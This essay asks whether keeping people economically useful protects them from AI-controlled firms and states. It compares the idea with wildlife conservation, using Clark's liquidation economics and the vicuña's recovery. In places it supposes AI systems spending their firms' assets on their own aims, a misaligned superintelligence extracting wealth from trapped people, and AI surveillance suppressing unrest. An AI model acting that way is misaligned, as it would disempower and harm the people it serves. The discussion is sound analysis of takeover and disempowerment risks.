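# Does making people economically indispensable protect their interests against powerful AI?

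## What would it mean to protect people by making them economically indispensable?

A group is economically indispensable when powerful actors would lose income or capability they could not cheaply replace if the group were harmed or absent. Skilled workers in a tight labour market are indispensable to some degree, as are taxpayers in a country without oil. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect AI systems to take over most paid work, and they worry that firms and states will then have little reason to look after anyone who brings in no money. Much of their remedy is to keep people economically useful for as long as possible.

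The remedy relies on instrumental value, which something has only because it serves another end, such as profit. Intrinsic value is the value something has for its own sake. A firm that buys health insurance for its engineers because sick engineers write bad code values their health instrumentally, but the engineers still get the insurance. So the remedy, if it works, works even on actors with no goodwill. For example, Legal Planet's *Do Androids Dream of Endangered Sheep* (2018) suggests that superintelligent AIs that set their own goals might still prevent air and water pollution because it would make their human workers ill.

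Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article, adds a reason to think that protection based on goodwill alone would not last. It describes two hypothetical AI-run states in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to fulfilling its citizens' every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger, perhaps takes over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people too. The article concludes that people should try to stay economically relevant.

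Such states are one kind of AI-controlled actor. The term covers any firm, state body or software agent whose important decisions are made by AI systems, whoever formally owns it. A human can therefore own a firm that an AI controls. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", whose human owner has a reason to stop the AI from spending the firm's assets on its own aims. It also considers the objection that AIs could end up controlling much of the economy through A-corps.

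### The claim that institutions served people because they needed them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what people stand to lose. The title refers to humans losing influence as they are steadily replaced in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states currently serve human interests fairly well, though nothing inherent in these systems guarantees it. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and so have to keep people fed, trained and reasonably willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society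 without it.

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mostly because somebody pays them to work. States have also needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that needs an educated workforce builds schools, and one that needs a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people, who may refuse an order.

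If AI replaces workers, firms that insist on human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Employers and students stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and household spending shrinks too. Tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits, so the state loses a reason to develop its citizens' abilities, and automated policing removes officers who might have refused orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource rather than taxes on its people's work.

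The state could tax AI and distribute the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on an institution that is itself losing its reasons to serve their interests. A government that pays everyone's income has leverage over everyone, whereas previously people had some leverage over the government.

They claim that dependence on people set a limit on how badly a system could treat them, since one that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. They don't claim that being needed ever guaranteed decent treatment. States that depended on their people have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Being useful therefore seems to secure only a minimum standard of treatment, possibly a low one.

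Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario is too technologically deterministic, because every feedback loop in it makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects movements, counter-movements and open conflict, any of which could disrupt or reverse the trend. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but a weaker objection to the account of why institutions have served people. It also gives little support to relying on economic usefulness for protection, because people who organise and win concessions after losing their jobs are protected by something else. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but fear that a state with AI surveillance could predict and suppress unrest before it exerts any pressure.

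### Prolonging usefulness, then replacing it

Drago and Laine (2025) base a plan on a similar diagnosis in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states, companies and bureaucracies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by credible threats. AI that replaces labour removes the return and, in a well-armed autocracy, may also weaken the threat. The "intelligence curse" is the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people, and the name echoes the resource curse of countries rich in oil or minerals.

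The plan has three steps. The first, "avert", means strengthening the world's defenses against AI catastrophes, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for pathogens and using AI to rewrite insecure software. Drago and Laine think this step matters for people's jobs because a disaster, or the fear of one, would push governments to restrict control of AI to a few actors, which they regard as the most likely trigger of the curse.

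The argument depends mostly on the second step, "diffuse", which has two stages. In the short term, developers should build tools that make people more productive, rather than agents that do the whole job, and should spread those tools widely. Drago and Laine thought in 2025 that this stage could last at least a few years and that deliberate choices about technology could extend it. They want the time partly because politics is slow, and a society that discovers and undergoes full automation within one election cycle will probably handle it badly. They also want it because the longer people earn, the more of them can acquire skills, data and a stake in the AI economy before their labour loses its market value.

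They accept that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete economically in the longer term, and that people's role will shift to delegating, owning and setting goals. They picture an economy of AI agents, each aligned in detail to one person and earning that person's income, which the state would tax. They write that they "don't pretend that human augmentation can be an infinitely durable fix", but they reject the view that only permanent solutions deserve attention.

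The third step, "Democratize", is to tie institutions more closely to the people they serve while those people still have the power to demand it. It includes campaign finance and anti-corruption reform, AI advocates that represent citizens' views to policymakers, and preparations for a time when many people earn nothing, such as a sovereign wealth fund that pays citizens directly or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs.

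The plan doesn't depend on people staying useful forever, so the objection that they probably can't doesn't refute it. Its weak point is the handover. People would have to turn a temporary bargaining position into ownership and control, and keep that ownership after the bargaining position had gone.

A smaller claim in the essays looks weak. Drago and Laine suggest that if even a small fraction of people remain economically relevant, states and companies will still invest in people generally to cultivate the outliers. But an institution looking for one gifted child in ten thousand has a reason to test them all, and little reason to keep the others comfortable once it has the results. Drago and Laine concede that tools of this kind could make it harder to compete and widen inequality.

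### Five ways of bringing in money

A revenue stream is continuing income that depends on the animal or person being there. A person can be a revenue stream in several ways, each of which fails under different conditions.

The simplest way to make people economically indispensable is through their work. A worker remains a source of revenue until a substitute can do the same job well enough for its price, even if it isn't better at everything.

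People also supply data and judgement. Drago and Laine argue that when AI can cheaply process any information it receives, the information itself becomes the scarce resource, such as what a small manufacturer knows about its machines or a shopkeeper about the street. They want people to own such data, sell it through data marketplaces and avoid parting with it irreversibly for too little. Once a dataset has been copied, others can keep profiting from it without the person who supplied it. Judgement is a better source of income than data if the buyer has to keep coming back for it.

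Companies also need people as customers, and states need them as taxpayers, but these needs mostly can't outlast human work. Customers can spend only what they earn, own or are given. If a state taxes an AI company, pays the money to citizens and then taxes their purchases, it is collecting its own money again, and the citizens are a net cost to it. Drago and Laine describe a social contract in which people count as consumers because they also count as producers, and expect firms to rely on people as customers only "for a short time" after the jobs go. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use called a token tax, concludes that legislatures should pass it before governments lose the incentive to do so.

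Last, a person can hold a role that the law reserves for humans. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards, or serving as senior executives. Every company would then need some people, however capable its software. But a reserved role lasts only as long as the law behind it. Kulveit and colleagues are cautious about such laws and expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

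### "Use it or lose it"

Wildlife conservation has tried this approach for decades. Commodified conservation protects animals or habitats by selling something they provide, so that keeping them is profitable. The product may be a photo safari, a hunting trophy, a skin, a fleece or a horn that grows back.

Child (2012), in *The sustainable use approach could save South Africa's rhinos*, recounts the history as an advocate of sustainable use. After guns, railways and world markets had devastated species such as the American bison, colonial powers met in London in 1900 and 1933 and responded by setting up parks, restricting the sale of wildlife and placing it under state control. After the Second World War, the main threat to wildlife became crop farming and cattle. A farmer who could not profit from the antelope on his land had good reason to replace it with cattle. From the 1960s, after a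 conference at Arusha in 1961, conservationists in southern and eastern Africa adopted the mantra "use it or lose it". Park authorities in southern Africa gave landholders the right to use the wildlife on their land and encouraged them to make money from it.

Child condenses the theory into the hypothesis that if wildlife is valuable and the value goes to the landholder, he will probably look after it as he would livestock. Price and ownership together give four cases. Where the price is high and ownership is strong, the animals survive. Where the price is high but ownership is weak, there is open access, meaning nobody can stop others from taking the resource, and poachers and hunters kill off the animals. A low price with weak ownership produces what Child calls the "no hope economy", in which livestock or crops replace the wildlife. A low price with strong ownership usually ends the same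 way, but Child, though an advocate of markets, accepts that some animals survive here because somebody pays a subsidy or the owner likes them.

The best-known critical phrase is the title of Kathleen McAfee's article "Selling nature to save it?" (1999). McAfee wrote about the World Bank, the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the idea that nature would "earn its own right to survive" through tourism, timber, pollution permits and rights to traditional crop varieties. She objected that pricing local nature in dollars, euros or yen separates it from the place and people it belongs with, and strengthens global elites' claim to the largest share of it. Her objection concerns who decides and who gets the money, so a person can accept all of the advocates' population figures and still share it.

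The dispute continues. Koot, Büscher and Thakholi (2024), in *Southern Africa is seen as a leader in wildlife conservation*, call the region's market-driven approach deeply flawed. Kopnina takes a middle position in *Nature, Natural Resources and Valuation in the Anthropocene*, arguing that economic interest combined with strict regulation can protect animals, while noting criticism that approaches built around human benefit fail species that are of no use to people.

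### Why wildlife is a fair test

No published study appears to compare commodified conservation directly with the proposal to keep people economically useful. Two works make related comparisons. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses the ways humans treat animals, from care to exploitation, as a model for how a superintelligence might treat people. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy* considers the hope that AIs would preserve people as conservationists preserve species, and rejects it mainly because AIs will probably end up with strange desires. Both are about what the stronger party feels or wants, and neither discusses animals that are conserved because they bring in money.

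Yet paid conservation is the closest analogy. A stronger party controls the conditions in which a weaker one lives, values the weaker one mainly for the income it brings, and could put the land or the money to some other use. Unlike antelope, people can sue, strike and vote. Those abilities may well protect them, but they are separate from the claim being tested, that revenue gives the stronger party enough reason to take care of the weaker one.

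If anything, the animal record makes that claim look stronger than it is, because many people who sell safaris also love elephants, and laws protect elephants that earn nothing. If Anyone Builds It calls the human taste for preservation a "weird contingent drive", which an AI has no particular reason to share. So a thriving population is good evidence for the proposal only where money, rather than affection or law, kept the animals alive. Failures are easier to interpret, because if revenue did not save animals whose owners were also fond of them, an indifferent owner would hardly have done better.

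### What counts as protection

Child remarks that no domestic species has gone extinct because it was valuable. This is a strong point about extinction, but it is also true of broiler chickens, which survive as a breed while the birds themselves live badly. Protection therefore has to mean several things, such as survival and welfare, and one can improve while another gets worse.

| Measure | For animals | For people |
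|---|---|---|
| Survival | The population continues to exist | People stay alive and can meet basic needs |
| Numbers | How many animals the arrangement supports | How many people it covers, and whom it leaves out |
| Quality of life | Food, health, space, freedom from pain and fear | Health, comfort, security, freedom |
| Share of the income | What returns to the animals' upkeep and habitat, and to those who live beside them | What people keep of the money they bring in |
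| Say over one's own fate | None for the animals; for those who live beside them, rights over land and its use | Power to vote, bargain, refuse or leave |

Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same distinction to describe their scenario. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but lose influence over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they either struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy or live like cattle on an industrial farm, which do very well by the measures of survival and numbers but neither understand nor influence the systems that feed and house them.

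*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It calls this loss permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Its measure of human agency, which runs from 0 to 1, does not specify how influence is distributed among people. The other measures have the same gap, which matters because an average can rise even when most people lose out.

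### Who stands where

In this comparison, people most naturally correspond to the animal, which earns the money. Every scheme of this kind also involves a custodian, the person, community or company that controls the animals and pays for their upkeep, and many custodians are poor. *A Call to Champion Sustainable Use of Wildlife* describes marginalised communities in southern Africa who live alongside some of the world's most dangerous species. Researchers writing in Daily Maverick in 2026 report that more than 80% of the remaining wild plant and animal populations in sub-Saharan Africa live outside formally protected areas, where their future depends on whether people living nearby see them as an asset or a liability.

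Unlike the buffalo, a villager with a legal share in the hunting fees holds a right, can complain, and can put up a fence and plant maize if the payments stop. But the villager also loses crops to trampling, and may see little of the income because of elite capture, in which officials, firms or local leaders take most of a benefit meant for a wider group.

People facing AI-controlled actors could be in either position. Someone whose labour or attention earns money for a company, and who has nowhere else to go, is roughly in the animal's position. Someone who owns data or shares, or holds a legally reserved role, is closer to the custodian because they have something to license or withhold. An ordinary employee who is free to resign has something in common with both. In these terms, Drago and Laine's second stage is an attempt to move people from the animal's position to the custodian's before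 their labour stops earning money.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) shows how much the difference could matter. It assumes a superintelligence that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity, and works out its incentives. If people can move between rival superintelligences, one that robs them too freely drives them away and lowers its own future income. If they are trapped, it takes some of what they make and leaves the rest. If they can credibly threaten to produce only enough to live on, robbery is no longer profitable, and a patient superintelligence does better by paying for goods in advance. An antelope can sometimes wander onto the next farm, but only people can threaten to produce less, and the threat works only while the superintelligence wants what they produce.

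## When does a profit-seeking owner keep a living asset rather than sell it off?

Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that even a sole owner with secure title and no poachers or rivals sometimes makes the most money by selling every animal and investing the proceeds. Child's hypothesis that valuable animals survive where the landholder firmly owns them therefore doesn't always hold. It rests on the common-sense assumption that an owner will sell the surplus and keep the breeding animals, because he bears the whole loss if the herd disappears.

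But a profit-seeking owner compares a herd with every other investment. The yearly return available elsewhere is the owner's discount rate, the rate at which later income counts for less. If money in bonds or factories grows much faster than the herd, the owner gains from liquidation, which means selling or using up a living asset now instead of keeping it for future income.

### Clark's rule

Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, set out the model for a fishery with one owner. The stock of animals, x, grows by F(x) a year and the owner harvests h a year, so the stock changes by F(x) − h. Growth is zero when there are no animals or the habitat is full, and each additional animal adds less growth than the one before. An animal sells for a fixed price p and costs c(x) to catch, which falls as x rises because plentiful animals are easier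 to find. The owner earns (p − c(x))h a year and wants to maximize the present value of these profits, discounted at rate δ.

The best stock to hold follows from a short argument. Suppose the owner keeps the stock steady by harvesting exactly its growth, for a yearly profit of (p − c(x))F(x). Taking one extra animal today brings in p − c(x) at once. It also leaves the stock one animal smaller for good, which lowers every later year's profit by (p − c(x))F′(x) − c′(x)F(x), the derivative of yearly profit with respect to the stock. A loss of that size every year for ever is worth that amount divided by δ today. At the best stock the gain equals the loss:

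p − c(x) = [(p − c(x))F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)] / δ

Rearranging gives the rule:

**F′(x) − c′(x)F(x)/(p − c(x)) = δ**

F′(x) is the extra yearly growth from one more living animal. The second term, the "marginal stock effect", is the yearly saving in catching costs from one more living animal, divided by the profit on an animal. Since c′(x) is negative, the minus sign makes this term positive. The left side is therefore the full return on leaving an animal alive, which Clark and colleagues call the stock's "own rate of interest". The owner keeps animals up to the point where this return equals δ.

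An owner whose stock is above this level should harvest as fast as possible, and one whose stock is below it should stop harvesting. The same reasoning can therefore lead an owner to empty a healthy fishery or to close an overfished one. Clark and colleagues wrote mainly about boats that have no resale value. Once an owner has bought such boats, only their running costs matter, so the owner may fish the stock down further than someone who could still sell the fleet.

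Sometimes no stock above zero satisfies the rule, and the owner profits most by harvesting the whole herd. Clark's result requires two conditions. First, the price must exceed the cost of catching an animal even as the stock approaches zero, which Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, credits Clark with stressing. Second, the discount rate must exceed the species' maximum growth rate, F′(0), as Cropper (1988) summarises the finding in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*.

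How far δ must exceed F′(0) depends on catching costs. If an animal costs the same to catch however few remain, the stock effect is zero and any discount rate above F′(0) leads to liquidation. If costs rise as the herd shrinks, each animal left alive makes later catches cheaper, so the owner may need a higher return elsewhere to sell off the herd. The stock effect can't exceed F(x)/x, the growth rate per head, if the cost curve gets steeper as the herd shrinks and the price is above the cost of the last catch. Since F(x)/x is never higher than F′(0), the maximum growth rate, a discount rate above 2F′(0) is then always enough for liquidation.

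### A herd of 1,000 animals

Take a herd of 1,000 animals, each worth $1,000, that grows by 4% a year. Selling the growth brings in $40,000 a year and leaves the herd intact. Selling the whole herd brings in $1 million, which earns $100,000 a year if the owner can get 10% elsewhere, but only $30,000 at 3%. So the owner sells up at 10% and keeps the herd at 3%, and the break-even return is 4%. (This ignores upkeep, catching costs and the fall in price when 1,000 animals reach the market together.)

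The example gives the owner only two options, but Clark's rule applies to one animal at a time and often favours something in between. Suppose the land can hold 2,000 animals and growth follows the standard logistic curve, F(x) = 0.08x(1 − x/2,000). A herd of 1,000 grows by 40 a year, but growth peaks at that size, so the thousandth animal adds nothing to it. The owner does better by selling animals until the growth added by the last one kept matches what the money from selling it could earn elsewhere.

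| Return elsewhere | Yearly income, keeping all 1,000 | Yearly income, selling all | Most profitable herd | Yearly income with that herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $40,000 | $30,000 | 625 | $45,625 |
| 6% | $40,000 | $60,000 | 250 | $62,500 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $100,000 | 0 | $100,000 |

At 6%, the owner sells three quarters of the herd and can still claim to be conserving the species. An income motive may therefore save some animals but not most of them.

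Owners have more reason to keep animals that bring in income while alive. In the simplest version of the rule, the best stock is the one at which the growth from one more animal equals the interest rate. *Aspects of Species Extinction* (Fisher 1987) adds a term for benefits that increase with the size of the living stock. Fisher had in mind genetic information useful to medicine and farming, but the same term can represent income from photo tourism. If each living animal is worth $1,000 and brings in an extra $60 a year from visitors, the owner earns an extra 6%. Added to 4% growth, this makes keeping the whole herd as profitable as selling it and earning 10% on the proceeds. Fisher concludes that such benefits always raise the best stock and make extinction less likely, though still possible.

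### Expensive last animals and small herds

Sinn objected to this theory, though he was responding to a 1977 article by the economist V. L. Smith rather than to Clark. Smith had concluded that if a species grows slowly enough, the best plan ends in its extinction. Sinn traced this to Smith's assumption that, however few fish remain, some small amount of labour can always catch them at a profit. He replaced it with an older assumption from the fishery economist H. S. Gordon, that the catch per fisherman depends only on the number of fish and falls towards zero as that number does. The cost of catching each fish then rises without limit, so the owner stops before the species is extinct.

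Suppose it costs $50 to catch an animal from a herd of 1,000, and the cost doubles whenever the herd halves. When 50 animals are left, catching one costs $1,000, the same as its sale price, so this owner will leave those 50 alone, however slowly they breed. Sinn concludes that slow growth alone doesn't drive a species to extinction.

The objection doesn't refute Clark's result, which already required that even the last animals be profitable to catch. Sinn accepts that this can happen. Scattered fish get harder to find as they get rarer, but shoaling fish such as the Peruvian anchovy may still fill a boat's nets right down to the last catch. Sinn adds that many species need a minimum number of animals to sustain themselves. If the herd in the example needs 80, an owner who leaves 50 will still wipe it out.

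*Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (2014) gives another reason why hunting can stay profitable: a shrinking population may retreat into a smaller area, where hunters still find it easily. In its model, which assumes open access, extinction becomes possible when a 1% fall in supply raises the price by a larger percentage than a 1% fall in the population reduces the catch. A luxury product that becomes more expensive as it gets rarer can therefore pay for an increasingly difficult hunt. On a fenced ranch, rising search costs offer almost no protection, because the owner can easily find the remaining animals.

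Cropper found that a herd's starting size can matter more than the discount rate. In Cropper's model, benefits rise less than proportionally with the harvest, and they also rise with the size of the herd. Extinction can be the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate if the species has a minimum viable population, the herd starts close enough to that threshold, and harvesting below it brings some profit. Growth near the threshold is so slow that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest. Without such a threshold, a discount rate above the maximum growth rate makes it profitable to drive a small herd to extinction, but a herd that starts large may survive at the same rate.

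Olson and Roy (1996) proved in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* that keeping the stock can pay even when the discount rate exceeds the stock's growth rate at every size, provided returns depend strongly enough on the stock. In their numerical example, a very small population grows by 10% a period, and an additional unit of stock never yields more than 37% growth. The owner also has a cost that falls as the stock gets larger.

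At a discount rate of 10%, the owner in this example never liquidates, and stops harvesting while the stock is low. At 45%, the owner liquidates a small stock but keeps a larger one, even though no stock grows that fast. At 47%, the owner liquidates both small and large stocks and keeps only those in between. An owner with a large stock would otherwise harvest it down to a size where liquidation is more profitable, so it is better to liquidate at once. An owner may therefore keep animals even when other investments return more than the stock's growth, but only if the animals earn something by being alive, beyond what their offspring sell for.

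### Land and guards

Clark's model came out of fishery economics, and the open sea, unlike land, has few other uses. Swanson (1994), in *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised*, argued that a state chooses among species as an investor chooses among assets, and drops those with either a low value or a low growth rate. These species may die out even if nobody sells them.

Swanson's thesis, *The International Regulation of Extinction*, gives the mathematics. The number of animals a habitat can support now depends on how much land the owner assigns to them, and the owner pays for that land by giving up its best other use, its opportunity cost. The owner adds land until the following holds:

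(value of one more living animal × extra yearly growth from one more hectare) / price of a hectare = return elsewhere

A similar condition applies to spending on guards, wardens and the institutions that control access. For a profit-seeking owner to keep it, an animal has to earn a competitive return on its land and the cost of its protection, as well as on its own market value.

This can reverse the decision in the example. At 3% interest, the owner keeps the herd. But suppose the herd occupies 5,000 hectares on which cattle would earn $15 a hectare after costs. Replacing the herd would then bring in $105,000 a year ($75,000 from cattle and $30,000 in interest), compared with $40,000 from keeping the wild animals. Replacement can therefore be more profitable even if the owner is patient and the wild animals breed quickly.

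Swanson describes three routes to extinction. In the first, owners sell valuable but slow-growing assets, such as tropical hardwoods, and invest the money elsewhere. In the second, they clear land for ranching and destroy insects and plants that nobody has named. In the third, governments decline to pay for protection, and hunters take whatever they can reach. Swanson puts the African elephant in the third category. Its numbers fell from about 1.3 million to 600,000 in the 1980s. Sudan, the Central African Republic, Tanzania and Zambia together lost over half a million elephants, and spent only about $15 per square kilometre on parks and protection. Because an elephant needs about half a square kilometre of good grazing and its population grows by at most 6% a year, Swanson regards the neglect as a tacit decision not to invest. The low spending is consistent with that explanation, but the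 governments may instead have been too poor to protect an asset worth having.

A higher price has opposite effects in the two models. In the open-access version of Clark's model, it leads to more hunting and fewer animals, which supports trade bans. In Swanson's, it gives the landholder a reason to set aside land and pay guards, so a ban may remove the only reason to keep the land for the animal rather than for cattle. Like Child, Swanson accepts that where access is already open, a higher price speeds up the decline. *Trade tragedy and the commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) also treats ownership as variable, sorting resource-rich economies into three groups by how well they can enforce property rights as world prices change.

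### A keep-or-replace rule for people

Clark's rule doesn't carry over directly to people, because nobody harvests them, and where slavery is illegal, a firm can't sell its staff and invest the proceeds. Swanson's version carries over better. People occupy land, use energy and need care, and an AI-controlled actor interested only in income would compare what they bring in with what those resources could earn in other uses. To abandon people, it would only have to stop paying for their support. Scattered fish are expensive to catch, which protects the last few. People would have no such protection, because withdrawing support from the last person costs no more than withdrawing it from the first.

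Let y be the yearly income a person brings the actor, u the cost of the person's upkeep, and R the rent that the land and energy used by the person would earn in their best other use. The actor continues its support as long as

y ≥ u + R

If y and u stay fixed while R grows continuously at rate g, support ends when R has grown to equal y − u, which happens after

**t = ln((y − u)/R) / g**

These figures are illustrative assumptions, not forecasts. Suppose a person brings in $60,000 a year and costs $15,000 to support, so y − u is $45,000, and suppose R starts at $5,000. The person is worth keeping until R has grown ninefold, which takes about 22 years at 10% growth and about 7 at 30%.

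Becoming more productive extends support by surprisingly few years. Doubling y − u to $90,000 adds about 7 years at 10% growth and a little over 2 years at 30%. A growing margin helps much more. If y − u grows by 5% a year while R grows by 10%, support lasts 44 years, and if the margin keeps pace with R, support never ends. If the margin shrinks by 10% a year because substitutes get cheaper, support lasts 11 years. AI's effect on wages therefore matters more than how far people's earnings exceed their costs today.

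Like Clark's slow-growing animals, people also take a long time to raise. Suppose a child costs $15,000 a year for 18 years and then brings in $45,000 a year, after upkeep, for 45 years. Ignoring rent, and at a discount rate of 3%, the upbringing costs about $209,000 in present value and returns about $648,000. At 10%, it costs $125,000 and returns $74,000. An actor that could earn 10% elsewhere would employ the adults it already had but not raise any more children.

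The rule leaves out some reasons why even a selfish actor might keep people longer. Fisher's other model, about developing wild land, covers decisions that are irreversible and where better information is on the way. Suppose keeping a group costs an actor $5,000 this year, and next year it will learn whether the group is worth $40,000 or will lose it $40,000, with equal odds. The group's average value next year is zero, so an actor that ignored the coming information would drop the group now. But an actor that waits can keep the group if the news is good and drop it if the news is bad, which gains it $20,000 on average for its $5,000. This protects people only while their loss would be hard to reverse, and a small reserve population might be enough to keep the option open.

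Each person may also be worth more in a larger group, as in Olson and Roy's model. A city full of engineers can earn more per engineer than a village with three, which gives an actor a reason to keep many of them. By the same logic, a community that has already shrunk may no longer be worth supporting.

Law and ownership are bigger omissions. A law can require the actor to support people whose earnings don't cover their costs, or forbid it to take the land they live on. Ownership determines who benefits when land and energy become more valuable. A tenant comes closer to losing support, while someone who owns the land and the power supply can rent them out and grow richer.

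## Did animal populations rise because the animals earned money?

Advocates of protecting wildlife by making money from it can point to several recoveries. The vicuña, a small wild relative of the llama, went from roughly 10,000 animals in the 1960s to about 450,000. People also earn money from mountain gorillas, Australia's saltwater crocodiles and the wildlife on Namibia's communal lands, all of which have become more numerous.

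But other changes usually accompanied the money. Governments banned hunting and hired guards, foreign donors paid for staff and research, and in some places a war ended. To isolate the effect of the revenue, researchers would need a similar population that had the bans, guards and donations but earned nothing, and conservation schemes seldom include one. Without it, they can still check whether numbers rose before or after the first sale, and sometimes they can compare the animals with similar ones nearby that earned nothing.

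### Vicuñas recovered before anyone could legally sell their wool

Vicuñas live on the high plains of the Andes and grow one of the world's finest and most expensive fibres. Hunters nearly wiped them out for it. According to *Trade in Vicuña Fibre* (Kasterine and Lichtenstein, 2018), the Incas controlled the capture of vicuñas, but after the Spanish conquest anyone with a weapon could hunt them. Numbers fell from 400,000 in the 1950s to around 10,000 by 1967. Other estimates of the low point range from 6,000 in the mid-1960s (*How an Ancestral Peruvian Ceremony Is Saving the Once-Endangered Vicuña*, Smithsonian Magazine) to 14,500 in 1960 (*Weaving a vicuña shawl*, Vilá and Arzamendia, 2022).

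Writing for the International Trade Centre, a joint agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization, Kasterine and Lichtenstein credit trade for the vicuña's recovery. In 1980 Peru adopted a plan under which highland communities would shear live vicuñas and sell the fibre. "The result was a dramatic recovery in vicuña numbers," they write. The communities had rights only to fibre from live animals, so they could not legally profit from killing a vicuña. A fleece weighs about 200 grams and has sold for up to $500 a kilo, according to the US government's notice in the Federal Register (2002), so one shearing brings in at most about $100. A community can shear the same vicuña every two years, whereas a poacher gets only one fleece from it. Herders who had resented vicuñas for eating their alpacas' grass now had a reason to guard them.

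This is a sensible mechanism, but the dates don't fit. CITES, the treaty that regulates international trade in threatened species, banned commercial trade in vicuña products in 1975 and did not lift the ban for the whole of Peru until 1994. Peru made its first sales under the new system in 1995. Vilá and Arzamendia accordingly describe a phase of strict protection from 1960 to 2000, with widespread live shearing only after that. Kasterine and Lichtenstein's own figures show how much of the growth came early:

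| Country | First legal fibre sales | 1969 | 1981 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1995 | 10,000 | 61,900 | 102,800 | 208,899 |
| Argentina | 1998 | 1,000 | 8,200 | 22,100 | 72,700–127,072 |
| Chile | 2002 | 500 | 8,000 | 19,800 | 15,500 |
| Bolivia | 2007 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 33,800 | 131,547 |

By 1981 Peru had six times as many vicuñas as in 1969, a growth rate of about 16% a year. The Los Angeles Times article *Peru Soon to Market a Treasure* (1986) reported at least 130,000 vicuñas across four countries when shearing was about to start. The early counts were rough: *Bolivia and the Vicuña* concluded that the species had probably died out in Argentina, where the table lists 1,000. The exact multiples are therefore unreliable, but miscounting is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

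The most careful vicuña counts come from northern Chile. Every year from 1975 to 1992, forestry staff followed fixed routes across 4,900 square kilometres and counted every vicuña they could see, with an estimated error of under 2%. *Density dependence in the camelid Vicugna vicugna* (Bonacic, Macdonald and colleagues, 2002) found that the population grew from about 2,000 to more than 20,000 and then levelled off, at least partly because of crowding. Females in larger family groups had fewer calves each. Chile did not sell any fibre until ten years later, so this is the closest case in the vicuña record to a population with protection but no revenue.

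That population had little room to grow. Bonacic and colleagues estimated that the land could feed about 180,000 to 186,000 vicuñas, but alpacas, llamas and sheep already used enough of it to feed 155,000. Protection allowed the vicuñas to fill most of the remaining seventh. Swanson's model implies that revenue might help get herders to give up more of the land, which a hunting ban can't do.

CITES's *Vicuña fibre harvesting and trade in Bolivia* (2019) makes the more modest claim that trade sped up a recovery already under way across the region. In absolute numbers, growth did speed up. The region gained nearly 100,000 vicuñas between 1981 and 1997, and about 280,000 in the following fifteen years. But a larger population produces more calves anyway, and the growth rate rose only from about 5% a year to a little over 6%. Before 1981 it had been nearly 16%.

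Bolivia's vicuña population grew by about 13% a year from 1981 to 1997, when there was no legal trade, but by only about 4% a year from 2012 to 2018, when trade was legal. The slowdown doesn't mean that trade did harm, because Bolivia's vicuñas may have been running out of room, as Chile's did. Communities also sheared only about 6% of Bolivia's vicuñas in 2018, so most of the animals earned no money that year.

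The best evidence that fibre money helped comes from poaching in Peru. According to government figures in EcoAméricas' *By a hair's breadth, Peru's vicuña avoids extinction... but now what?*, poachers killed 20,000 vicuñas in 1989 and fewer than 300 a year by the late 1990s. In between, Peru let communities protect the herds themselves and sell the fibre. About 800 communities joined, and they spent about 30% of their earnings on managing vicuñas, including paying guards for land that state patrols had never reached.

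However, 1989 was also the year Shining Path guerrillas attacked the headquarters of Pampa Galeras, Peru's main vicuña reserve, and forced it to close. It reopened a few years later, and by the late 1990s the guerrillas were no longer a serious threat. Peace and community guards could both explain the fall in poaching, and the figures don't separate their effects. EcoAméricas also reports that Peru's vicuñas increased from 31,000 in 1993 to 120,000 in 1997. That would be 40% growth a year in a species whose pregnancies last eleven and a half months, so part of the increase probably reflects a change in how they were counted.

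An advocate of trade could reply that the prospect of revenue already motivated protection in the 1960s. According to National Wildlife Federation's *Return of the Golden Fleece*, Antonio Brack, who led Peru's recovery plan, believed the benefits of conservation had to "accrue in people's wallets". Solutions Site reports that the community of Lucanas was to receive jobs and public works in exchange for moving its livestock out of the reserve. So the early protection may have been partly an investment, and local people did expect something in return.

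But someone had to pay the guards until sales began. From 1972 the West German government, which had no obvious stake in the wool, funded research, buildings and armed patrols in Pampa Galeras. The reserve's vicuña population grew by an average of 21% a year in the first years.

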